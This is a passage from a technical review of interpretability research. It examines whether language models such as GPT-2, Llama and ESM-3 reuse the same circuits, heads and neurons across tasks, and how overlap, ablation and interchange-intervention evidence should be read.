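Overlap also predicts transfer poorly. Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as failed when the borrowed circuit did worse than the native one by more than resampling the test prompts could explain, typically about 6 percentage points. The median overlap index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for the seven pairs that didn't transfer in either direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers have an index of 0.36, but each does as well on the other's prompts as the native circuit. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for recalling the third and the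 eighth object in a list have a higher index, 0.46, but fail in both directions. On questions about the eighth object, the third-object circuit recovers 39%, compared with 93% for the native circuit.

Nainani and colleagues found far more overlap between variants of the name task. A typical prompt has John and Mary going to a store and stops after "John gave a drink to". In the original account, the circuit detects the repeated name, John, and suppresses it. The researchers inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle, so that both names appeared twice and this procedure should have failed. GPT-2 small still preferred Mary about 89% of the time. The circuit for these prompts had the same 26 heads as the original. It had 120 connections, including all 110 of the original ones, for an overlap of 92%. With a third mention of Mary, the circuit had 130 connections and the overlap was 85%.

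These figures are high partly because the researchers started from the original circuit and added connections, so the new circuit was bound to contain the old one, although path patching confirmed that the same heads matter. Rai and colleagues made almost the same change in the same model, adding that Mary was talking on the phone. They ranked all the connections afresh for each variant, and the index for this kind of change was only 0.52 to 0.57. The circuits transferred well in only one direction. On the longer prompts, the original circuit recovered 61%, compared with 56% for the circuit found for those prompts. On the original prompts, the circuit for the longer prompts recovered 55%, compared with 73% for the original circuit.

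The work on names also shows how cross-task sufficiency can mislead. When Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit alone on the prompts with two Marys, its logit difference was 1.29 times that of the full model, and with three Marys it was 2.59 times. The ablation caused these high scores, which would otherwise suggest perfect transfer. In the original circuit, the only route from the prompt into the heads that detect repeated names starts at the second "John". The researchers had replaced all the other routes with averages, so these heads couldn't detect that Mary was repeated too, and the circuit always suppressed John. In the full model, head 8.6, one of the heads that suppress names, divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

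Restoring the routes from the second "Mary" made the circuit worse at the task but closer to the model, with 77% of the model's logit difference. A sufficiency above 100% is therefore a reason to check what the ablation removed. The same check applies to GPT-2 small's numerals circuit, which scored 114% on months, because nobody has established where the extra 14% comes from.

### When one circuit contains another

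The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't show that one task needs everything another needs and more. The clearest example of such a relation comes from models of proteins. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by filling in hidden ones. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how one of them, ESM-3, fills in an amino acid in a segment that occurs twice. They used three kinds of sequence:

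- random sequences with two identical copies of a segment
- natural proteins with two identical copies
- natural proteins with two approximate copies, which differ in up to half of their amino acids

ESM-3 was right at least 99% of the time with identical copies and 79% of the time with approximate ones. The researchers analysed only the cases it got right. To reach 85% recovery, they needed about 14% of the heads and MLP blocks for each kind of identical copy and about 17% for approximate copies.

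The circuit for approximate copies contained most of the parts of the other two circuits and outperformed them on their own tasks. The circuits for identical copies fell short on approximate copies. The researchers repeated the comparison five times with different samples. The larger circuit's size alone can't explain the overlap, because a random 17% of the model would contain only about 17% of any other circuit. Size may help explain the better scores, since a larger circuit usually recovers more of the model's performance.

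Pomerants and colleagues conclude that all three tasks share a core mechanism and that approximate copies need some further processing. This is a natural reading, but one-way transfer can also arise without a shared mechanism, as Rai and colleagues showed with a mixture of addition and box prompts. Their circuit for the mixture recovered 92% on addition and 70% on boxes, largely because it included both mechanisms side by side. Of its connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the box circuit. Someone who saw only the transfer scores might take it for a general circuit for both tasks.

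The same could happen with ordered sequences. A circuit found on a mixture of years, number words and months might do well on all three because it contains three separate lookup tables. ESM-3 might handle some approximate copies by exact matching and others in a different way. Pomerants and colleagues have better evidence for a shared core than the transfer scores, because they also studied individual heads and found some that attend from one copy of a segment to the matching position in the other.

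### What to report with an overlap figure

An overlap figure means little without the size of both circuits. Two random sets that each contain half of a model's parts have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.33, which is higher than the index for some variants of a single task in Rai and colleagues' study. A difference in size also limits the index. A set of seven heads and a set of five can't have an index above 5/7, or about 0.71, even if one contains the other. The cutoff for including a part is usually arbitrary, so it is better to report the overlap at several sizes.

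Researchers should also compare the overlap between the two circuits with two baselines. The first is the overlap between randomly chosen sets of heads, preferably drawn from the same layers as the circuits. The second is the overlap between circuits found for the same task with the same search method, which researchers can measure by splitting the prompts in half or rewording them. Without the same-task baseline, readers can't tell whether an index of 0.5 means that two tasks differ or that the search is noisy. Researchers should also run each circuit on the other's task and compare its recovery with that of the task's own circuit.

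The published lists for the year and sequence circuits give their sizes, so a random baseline can be calculated. The closest match to a same-task baseline is the rising-list circuit, which contains all seven year heads and two more, giving an index of 7/9, or 0.78. The index between the year circuit and the sequence heads is far lower, at 0.09, although different search methods may explain some of the gap. Neither paper gives figures for running its circuit on the other's task. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the name and colour tasks overlap by 78%, far more than expected by chance, but even that doesn't by itself show what the shared heads do.

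## Are the shared parts specific to one operation?

The heads that GPT-2 Medium uses for both the name task and the colour task might perform an operation that only these two tasks require, or they might be necessary for almost everything the model does. Researchers can test this by removing them and running the model on tasks unrelated to names or colours.

### Removing one task's circuit and testing another

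Li and Subramani ran the largest test of this kind. They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- choosing between two names
- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage
- answering multiple-choice science questions from an easy set and from a harder one, called ARC Easy and ARC Challenge

The five models have 2 to 4 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and Qwen3-4B.

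For each task, the researchers found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. Patching every part on every example would take too long, so they estimated each part's importance. They multiplied the change in the part's activity between the clean and corrupted prompts by a gradient, which measures how strongly the answer responds to small changes in that activity. They used two methods, EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, and RelP, which changes the rules for calculating it.

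The 10% of parts with the highest scores form the circuit for one example, Cᵢ. The parts that appear in at least half of the 1,000 example circuits form the task's consensus circuit, S. The researchers then calculated

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without S) / accuracy of the full model

specificity gap = (drop on a task without its own S) − (average drop on that task without another task's S)

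They measured accuracy on 200 further examples and removed parts by setting their output to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets every sum right. Its accuracy falls to 70% without a random set of parts, to 20% without the addition circuit, and to 22% on average without one of the other five circuits. Necessity is 0.5, so removing the addition circuit hurts accuracy much more than removing random parts. But the specificity gap is only 2 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit hurts addition almost as much on average.

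The researchers repeated all this with individual MLP neurons instead of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. The table gives the median for reuse and the mean across models and tasks for the rest.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

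The results for heads and MLP blocks are close to the invented example. The same components recur from one sum to the next, but removing another task's circuit damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit itself.

### Why component circuits look alike

The search method affects which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for a single task have an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks have an index of 0.56.

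Much of this overlap comes from MLP blocks, which EAP-IG ranks very highly. In Llama-3.2-3B, they are about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma models, they make up over 90%. The appendix tables show that the EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and includes all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, so circuits like these are almost bound to overlap.

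They also make the necessity score hard to interpret. The random set should contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, all drawn from outside it, but Gemma 2 2B has only two blocks outside the circuit and Llama-3.2-3B has none, so no properly matched set exists for either model. A model that has lost nearly all its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task, so the specificity gap would be close to zero whatever the blocks do.

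RelP's circuits contain more heads and overlap less, so they are a better check. Their average gap of 5.4 points comes almost entirely from the Gemma models, where it is 13 to 14 points each, compared with −1.0 to 1.1 in the other three models. But RelP's component circuits have a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them does little more harm than removing random parts. The component results are therefore good evidence that circuits at this level can't isolate what is specific to a task, but weaker evidence that the tasks share important mechanisms.

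Li and Subramani also kept only the components that appear in every example's EAP-IG circuit, then split each pair of circuits into the parts they share and the parts found in only one. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on five of the six tasks. Removing the exclusive parts usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own, so even those parts weren't specific to one task.

Addition was the exception. Removing the parts found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Heads and MLP blocks can therefore sometimes show specificity to a task, as they did here for the only one that involves calculating with numbers.

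### What the shared components do

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them are MLP blocks. The researchers looked more closely at the three heads, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 gives 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Models often have heads like this, which seem to park their attention there when they have nothing to move.
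- Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, and much of that goes to whatever the task is about. The digits get 34% in addition, and the names get 47% in the name task.
- Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the body of the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks it attends to the answer labels more than about nine in ten of the model's heads do.

Head 15.18 resembles the heads in the year circuit, which bring the start year to the end of the prompt. A head that fetches the relevant word in any task would appear in the circuits for years, prices and months without doing anything related to order. However, head 15.18's attention alone doesn't establish what it passes on.

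The researchers didn't examine the 14 MLP blocks, but they suggest that these blocks store facts, convert tokens into a form that later layers can use, or adjust information about position. If they are right, a shared MLP block is weak evidence of a shared operation. This applies to MLP 9 in GPT-2 small, which is in both the year and sequence circuits. The year circuit is more selective than most of the EAP-IG circuits, since it includes only 4 of the model's 12 MLP blocks. But Hanna and colleagues corrupted it only on prompts about numbers, so we don't know how much corrupting it would impair performance on unrelated tasks.

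### Ablation, thresholds and tasks

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments using averages over corrupted prompts instead of zeros. The component gaps rose slightly, from 0.7 to 1.6 points for EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 for RelP. The neuron gaps rose to 36.1 points for EAP-IG and 30.7 for RelP. The choice between these two kinds of ablation therefore doesn't explain the contrast between components and neurons.

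Circuit size affects specificity more. When each example contributes only its top 1% of components (between 3 and 12), the addition circuit is specific in most of the models. From 5% upwards, the gap mostly disappears. Neuron circuits also become less specific as they grow, with gaps of 18.1 and 14.8 points at 30%. A large circuit may include a small specific core and many parts that every task needs. The year circuit has 11 of GPT-2 small's 156 components, or 7%, within the range where Li and Subramani found little specificity in other models.

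The low necessity of the Boolean circuits is poor evidence that their components are unimportant, because the full models had little accuracy to lose. Boolean logic has two possible answers, and the models got only 57 to 88% of the expressions right. On the 200 test examples, Gemma 2 2B got 51%.

In the multiple-choice tasks, the corrupted prompts contain the same question with the answer options in a different order, so the circuits mainly reflect how the model finds the right letter. We can't conclude from these circuits that addition shares components with scientific knowledge.

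None of the six tasks involves order. This matters because damage to several tasks counts against a "later than" primitive only if some of those tasks don't use that operation. If years, prices and months all depended on the primitive, removing it would harm all three by similar amounts, so the primitive should fail a simple test of specificity.

### Smaller units

Removing a task's own neuron circuit harms that task far more than removing another task's circuit, though the name task is the main exception. Neuron circuits for different tasks also barely overlap, except those for the two sets of science questions. That pair has a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair exceeds 0.19 in any model. Neuron overlap therefore separates closely related tasks from the rest, which component overlap mostly fails to do.

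However, only about 4% of an example's neuron circuit belongs to the consensus. This is still well above chance, because if each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 circuits.

The 4% may also exaggerate how much the mechanism varies, because the top 10% includes more than 20,000 neurons per example, whether or not they all matter. In Gemma 2 2B, the appendix tables imply that 348 neurons recur in half of the addition examples when each example's circuit contains its top 1% of neurons. Using the top 10% adds over 21,000 neurons to each circuit but only about 500 to the recurring set.

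Li and Subramani also tried features from sparse autoencoders in Gemma 2 2B. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and over 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Specificity was about the same as for neurons, and the circuits were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. These results suggest that features are promising for arithmetic but improve little on neurons elsewhere. The autoencoders also missed between 6% and 53% of the variation in the model's activity, depending on the layer.

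The name task shows how a search for recurring parts can go wrong. Removing the 256 features that recur across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that determine the name vary between examples. Similarly, the parts that recur in every year-span prompt might respond to "lasted from the year", while the comparison itself uses different neurons for 1732 and 1785.

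### An addition feature that predicts years

The best-known example of a reused feature comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they found two routes to the answer:

1. One works with approximate sizes. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
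2. The other works with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together they give 95. The feature for 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table.

Lindsey and colleagues then looked for this feature in ordinary text and found it active in places with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where the model had to predict that a period of 38 or 39 minutes starting at minute 6 ends at minute 45. In a column of costs that rise in steps of about $9,000, it was active after a figure of about $26,000, just before one of about $35,000.

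In the most striking case, the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next item is the year of publication. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicts 1995. Five of the features from the plain sum are active, along with others that represent when the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. So the feature affects the predicted year in the way its role in plain sums would suggest.

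This meets a demanding standard for reuse, because the researchers identified the feature on sums and then confirmed its effect on a very different kind of text. But they report this intervention for only one citation, and for the other two texts they show only that the feature is active. They present their examples as success cases and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also leave open how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

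The same features can also contribute to an intermediate step in a calculation. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards 9, but they also feed into features that detect a longer expression and help produce 27. We would expect this flexibility from a primitive, though the operation here is addition rather than year comparison, and the evidence is again one prompt.

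The nearest equivalent is Goodfire's work on GPT-2 small. One feature that favours late years in the year prompt is also active in ordinary text when a series of dates reaches a later one, including a case where the date is in Roman numerals. Another feature favours numbers ending in 2 after some start years ending in 1, which is closer to picking the next number than to picking any later one.

A third feature raises even years when the start year is odd. In ordinary text it is most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons", and Goodfire describes it as a primitive for reasoning about opposites. A list of texts in which the feature is active is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Goodfire didn't change these features in other texts to see whether the output changed accordingly, as Anthropic did with the citation. Goodfire's transcoder is also imperfect,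 with a token accuracy of 59%.

### A general rule or many narrow ones?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models have no general adder and instead solve arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for the model to do arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and others respond when a number is even or when both numbers are the same. Every active neuron slightly raises the logits of some answers, and the right answer usually gets the highest total.

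The researchers could match 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. To test the account, they removed all neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The drop was partial because several patterns support each answer. When the researchers removed neurons from all the patterns that fit a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons for other patterns.

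They acknowledge that people defined the patterns and may impose familiar categories on a model. The models they studied treat a number like 226 as a single token, so models that read digit by digit might work differently.

The two accounts largely agree, though they sound opposed. The Anthropic feature is itself a narrow rule, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a set of such rules in the citation. So a "later than" primitive could also be a collection of rules, each valid for only some numbers, provided the same collection serves years, prices and months. The year circuit in GPT-2 small, where no single neuron makes the comparison, would fit this description. So would the rough cues that Sasaki and colleagues found when models compare quantities with units.

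It offers another explanation for the low reuse Li and Subramani found. If the last digits of two numbers are random, 6 and 9 come up together in only 2% of sums. A neuron that handles this case could be essential whenever it applies and still be left out of a circuit that includes only neurons needed in half of the examples. We should therefore expect low reuse across examples if the model adds with many narrow rules.

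Recent work supports the idea that models use the same rules for several formats. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each format. The overlap between the three rankings was highest when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell when they added more. Chance overlap would rise steadily as neurons were added, so the peak suggests that the formats share a small core set of neurons. These shared neurons also tended to respond to the same kinds of pattern in each format.

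The researchers then took calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected over 97% of the errors. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The result doesn't quite show this, because by these late layers the neurons are already raising the logit of the answer, so copying their activity may just copy the answer. All three formats also end in a number token, and some of the shared neurons may help produce numbers without calculating anything. A task that only requires the model to repeat a number would help identify those neurons.

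Even neurons that do calculate may not be specific to one operation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each of the four arithmetic operations matter only for that operation, while the rest also matter for at least one other. A neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 could be useful for both sums and differences, so finding it in both circuits wouldn't mean that the model adds and subtracts in the same way.

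*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) raises a related doubt about representations. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B further on arithmetic, then used a linear probe to read the model's state at the position of the answer. The probe could recover the last digit of each number being added, but hardly ever the last digit of the sum. They argue that training can produce orderly representations of numbers without producing a rule that extends addition beyond the range seen in training. The model is small, and a linear probe can miss information stored in another form. Still, neurons that reliably track the start year in dates, prices and lists could likewise be shared inputs to separate lookup tables.

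## Does a shared part do the same work in each task?

Merullo and colleagues counted the heads that two tasks share. They also used what they knew about the circuit for one task to repair the model's performance on the other, then checked whether the heads they hadn't changed responded as expected from the first circuit.

### Names and colours

The first task is the name task, or indirect object identification. In one example, Matthew and Robert are having fun at school, and the prompt stops after "Robert gave a ring to". The model should answer "Matthew". The second task, Colored Objects, gives the model one solved example and then a new question. For instance, a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on the table, and the model has to give the pencil's colour. GPT-2 Small does poorly on this task, so the researchers used the larger GPT-2 Medium. It prefers the right name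 every time but gives the right colour in only 49.6% of cases. It always answers with one of the three colours on the table, so its errors come from choosing the wrong one.

For the name task, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Robert" appears twice.
2. Three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) pass on a signal to ignore the repeated name.
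3. Mover heads, such as 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the remaining name and copy it into the answer. A negative mover head, 19.1, attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit.

The colour circuit begins and ends in much the same way. Many of the same heads detect that "pencil" appears twice, and most of the same mover heads copy a colour into the answer. In the middle, three content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) replace the inhibition heads. They bring information about the object in question to the end of the prompt. This information directs the mover heads' attention towards the right colour, whereas inhibition heads direct it away from wrong answers. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

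The two circuits share 25 of their 32 heads. Four heads (the inhibition heads and the negative mover) belong only to the name circuit, and the three content gatherers belong only to the colour circuit.

The heads shared by the two tasks mostly detect a repeated word or copy a word into the answer, while the heads that determine which word to copy largely differ, which the 78% overlap alone does not show. Merullo and colleagues therefore describe the common part as a general procedure for copying one of several options from the prompt. They also chose the colour task because it seemed to require the same strategy as the name task, so 78% is probably not typical of randomly chosen pairs of tasks.

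Merullo and colleagues also traced a circuit for the year task in GPT-2 Medium. It has 18 components, nine of them MLP blocks, which again do most of the comparing. Only three of the 18 are also in the name circuit, and only four are in the colour circuit. Three of the shared components are induction heads, which respond to repetition in all three tasks.

### Repairing the colour task

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the correct one. The negative mover head mostly attends to the first token of the prompt. If these four heads do the same work in both tasks, the model should improve at the colour task when they attend to the two incorrect colours instead. The researchers therefore forced each head to divide its attention equally between those two colours.

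| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention caused no new mistakes. But the rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend, and identifying two of the three colours as wrong reveals the right one. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so it would help here even if it had no connection to the rest of the name circuit.

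The effect on the mover heads is more informative. In the name circuit, the inhibition heads make the mover heads attend less to a word. If they do the same for colours, the mover heads should attend less to the wrong colours, even though the intervention does not change them directly. Their attention to the wrong colours did fall, by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7% and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Excluding the four forced heads, the change in each head's contribution had a correlation of 0.69 with its effect on the answer before the intervention.

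The two tasks could share 25 heads even if those heads did quite different things in each. The prediction about the mover heads could have failed, because the inhibition heads might have made the wrong colours less likely directly and left the mover heads unchanged. Head 12.3 does have some direct effect of this kind, but the researchers found it too small to explain the improvement. The correlation is less specific evidence, since heads that already influence the answer might gain most from any change that makes the answer clearer. Forcing other heads in the same layers to attend to the wrong colours would help rule that out.

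The experiment shows that the inhibition heads can steer the mover heads when the options are colours, but not that GPT-2 Medium normally uses them this way. Without the intervention, the inhibition heads don't help the model in the colour task. Replacing their output with its value from another prompt even improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the information about which object the question concerns may arrive too late for the inhibition heads to use it.

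They also found that heads can do the same work in two tasks without being among the most important for both. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for names are also among the ten most important for colours. In GPT-2 XL, the two sets of ten don't overlap, but four of the name heads also act as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both.

Whether a head does "the same work" can also depend on how we describe it. Given "The capital of France is", GPT-2 Medium uses seven mover heads, four of which also serve the name and colour tasks. These heads attend to "France" but raise the logit of "Paris", because early MLP blocks have already added information about the country at that position. Describing the heads as copying information from the position they attend to would fit all three tasks, but describing them as copying the word itself would be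 wrong for capitals.

### Moving a state between prompts

To force a head's attention, the experimenter must know the answer. An interchange intervention instead takes the replacement state from the model's own run on another prompt. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. To test whether the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at some location L, researchers run it on (1, 2, 3) but replace the state at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L holds only the first number, it should output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

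For any two inputs a and a′, the hypothesis requires that

algorithm(a, with the sum taken from a′) = network(a, with the state at L taken from a′)

If this holds for every pair of inputs, and the same is true of the algorithm's other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description whose variables respond to interventions as the network's states do. Researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange accuracy, the share of cases in which the network gives the predicted answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses this share to measure how closely the algorithm matches the network. Geiger and colleagues point out that an interchange intervention tests whether information in a network affects its answers, whereas a probe can find information that has no effect on them.

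The same method can test whether numbers and months share an operation. Suppose a model completes "The number after 3 is" with "4" and "The month after October is" with "November". Researchers take part of its internal state from the number prompt and insert it at the same place in the month prompt. The possible results are:

| What the moved state holds | Predicted answer to the month prompt |
|---|---|
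| "Third in order", in a form that both tasks use | April |
| The finished answer to the number prompt | 4 |
| Something that only the number task uses | November |
| Something that disrupts the month task | No consistent answer |

To answer "April", the model has to combine a position from the number prompt with the original prompt's request for a month. Neither prompt contains "April" or has it as the correct answer. One answer could be luck, so researchers would need to try many pairs of numbers and months.

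An answer of "April" would have two possible explanations. The moved state might hold "third", with the model then applying "next" in the month prompt. Or the model might have already worked out "fourth" in the number prompt, so that it only has to convert the result to a month. Changing the number prompt to "The number before 3 is" distinguishes the two. A state taken before the calculation would still hold "third" and produce "April", while one taken afterwards would hold "second" and produce "February". For "later than", the prediction is a range. If the month prompt calls for any month of the same year after October, the moved state should shift the likely answers from November and December to April through December.

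Feucht and colleagues have come closest to this experiment. Moving a state from "6+8=" into a month prompt often led Llama 3.1 to answer "February", but the operation was addition, not succession or comparison. Naganna and colleagues moved neuron activity between plain sums, code and word problems, but they may have moved only the answer. None of these experiments moved a state from one human language to another.

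### When the moved state is just the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a small study of two-step questions, raises the same problem. Yavuz asked three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify Simba. Yavuz took the activity of 12 MLP neurons from a simpler question, which asked only who the main character is, and inserted it at the end of the longer one. In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, the model then preferred the answer to the simpler question, such as "Simba". Inserting the activity of random neurons never had this effect.

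"Simba" is the answer to the simpler question, so this result is like getting "4" in the months example. The neurons may carry the answer without representing a step used to answer the longer question. A stronger test would be to insert "Japan" into a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and see whether the model answers "Tokyo".

The neurons don't seem to perform a general step either. Yavuz chose them separately for each question. They usually reversed the model's preference for the right answer on the question they were chosen for, but typically reduced it by only 9 to 18% on other questions. Some of the larger effect was disruption, because activity from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the preference considerably.

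Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a part can look reusable without carrying information specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. On new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the preference by 24%. But replacing their activity with values recorded on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but that signal was nearly the same on every question and had no detectable connection to the particular country or city.

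A component could therefore pass an ablation test on both years and months without representing order in either. This objection applies less to the year circuit, because Hanna and colleagues replaced its activity with values from the 1701 prompts instead of zeros. The answers changed, which shows that the circuit carries information about the start year.

### Shared reading and shared answers

Two tasks can also share task-relevant information without sharing the operation between reading the input and producing the answer. For example, both may need to find a number in the prompt or produce a certain kind of word at the end.

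The October 2026 study *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* illustrates how hard it is to tell whether a shared part does the same work in each task. The researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of Bs and Cs and found eight heads through which the counts affected its preference between "yes" and "no". They then removed these heads during a task in ordinary English, in which the model read 16 reports, some saying for example that an item was open and others that it was closed, and had to say whether one state had more support than the other. Accuracy, normally 77.2%, fell by 8.2 percentage points. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing eight heads chosen on the English task itself lowered it by 15.2.

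The heads may weigh evidence in both tasks, or they may help to turn any internal result into "yes" or "no". The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. Other results suggest that the heads' role depends a good deal on the answer words. The researchers also selected heads using the answers "various" and "successful". Removing those heads eliminated 77% of the effect of the counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected for "cat" and "dog" eliminated 64%. In a test with 256 pairs of answer words, the original heads met the paper's standard for a strong effect in only 6% of conditions.

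The selected heads have almost no effect when the researchers intervene at the positions of the symbols instead of the end of the prompt. This doesn't settle whether the heads do the same work in each task, because the model has to move the evidence to the end of the prompt before it can answer. The experiment also transferred only the choice of heads, not their activity, so it doesn't show that they hold the same information in both tasks.

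Changing the operation and the answer format separately would help show what a shared head does. A head that matters for every yes/no question, including ones with no evidence to weigh, probably helps produce the answer. If it matters whenever the model weighs evidence, whatever the answer words are, that is stronger evidence that it does the weighing. The year task needs the same test because years, prices and rising lists all require GPT-2 small to read a two-digit token and write another one.

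### More than one explanation can fit

Even if a circuit passes every test for two tasks, and moving a state between the tasks has the predicted effect, other circuits or algorithms might also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A".

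The researchers found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. That gave more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. Starting from the algorithm didn't solve the problem. Both of the XOR algorithms they tested fitted the network, and they found 159 ways of matching them to it with perfect interchange accuracy.

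These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues say the problem might not carry over to language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that it does. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the name task when everything else is set to zero, with a penalty for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of these circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, always preferred the right name but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, although random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

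Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many separate mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but some of their results are hard to reconcile with this. After they removed the first circuit, the model chose correctly between two names only 46% of the time, even though over 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent alternative, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 connections that the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

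The shared connections seem important. In a larger search for 20 circuits, only 11 connections appeared in all of them, yet those 11 scored over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues reply that no small core of connections is indispensable once the task is split by the order of the names. For each order, they found working circuits without the three most important connections.

The number of alternatives also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits for the name task was 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. A search that only rewards right answers may assemble a working circuit that the model doesn't normally use.

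### How much freedom should the test allow?

Interchange interventions face a similar problem when researchers have to search for the state to move. A variable such as "third in order" might be spread over many neurons, so researchers train a function, called an alignment map, to pick it out. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily complex maps can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name task when the maps were complex enough, even though the models couldn't perform the task.

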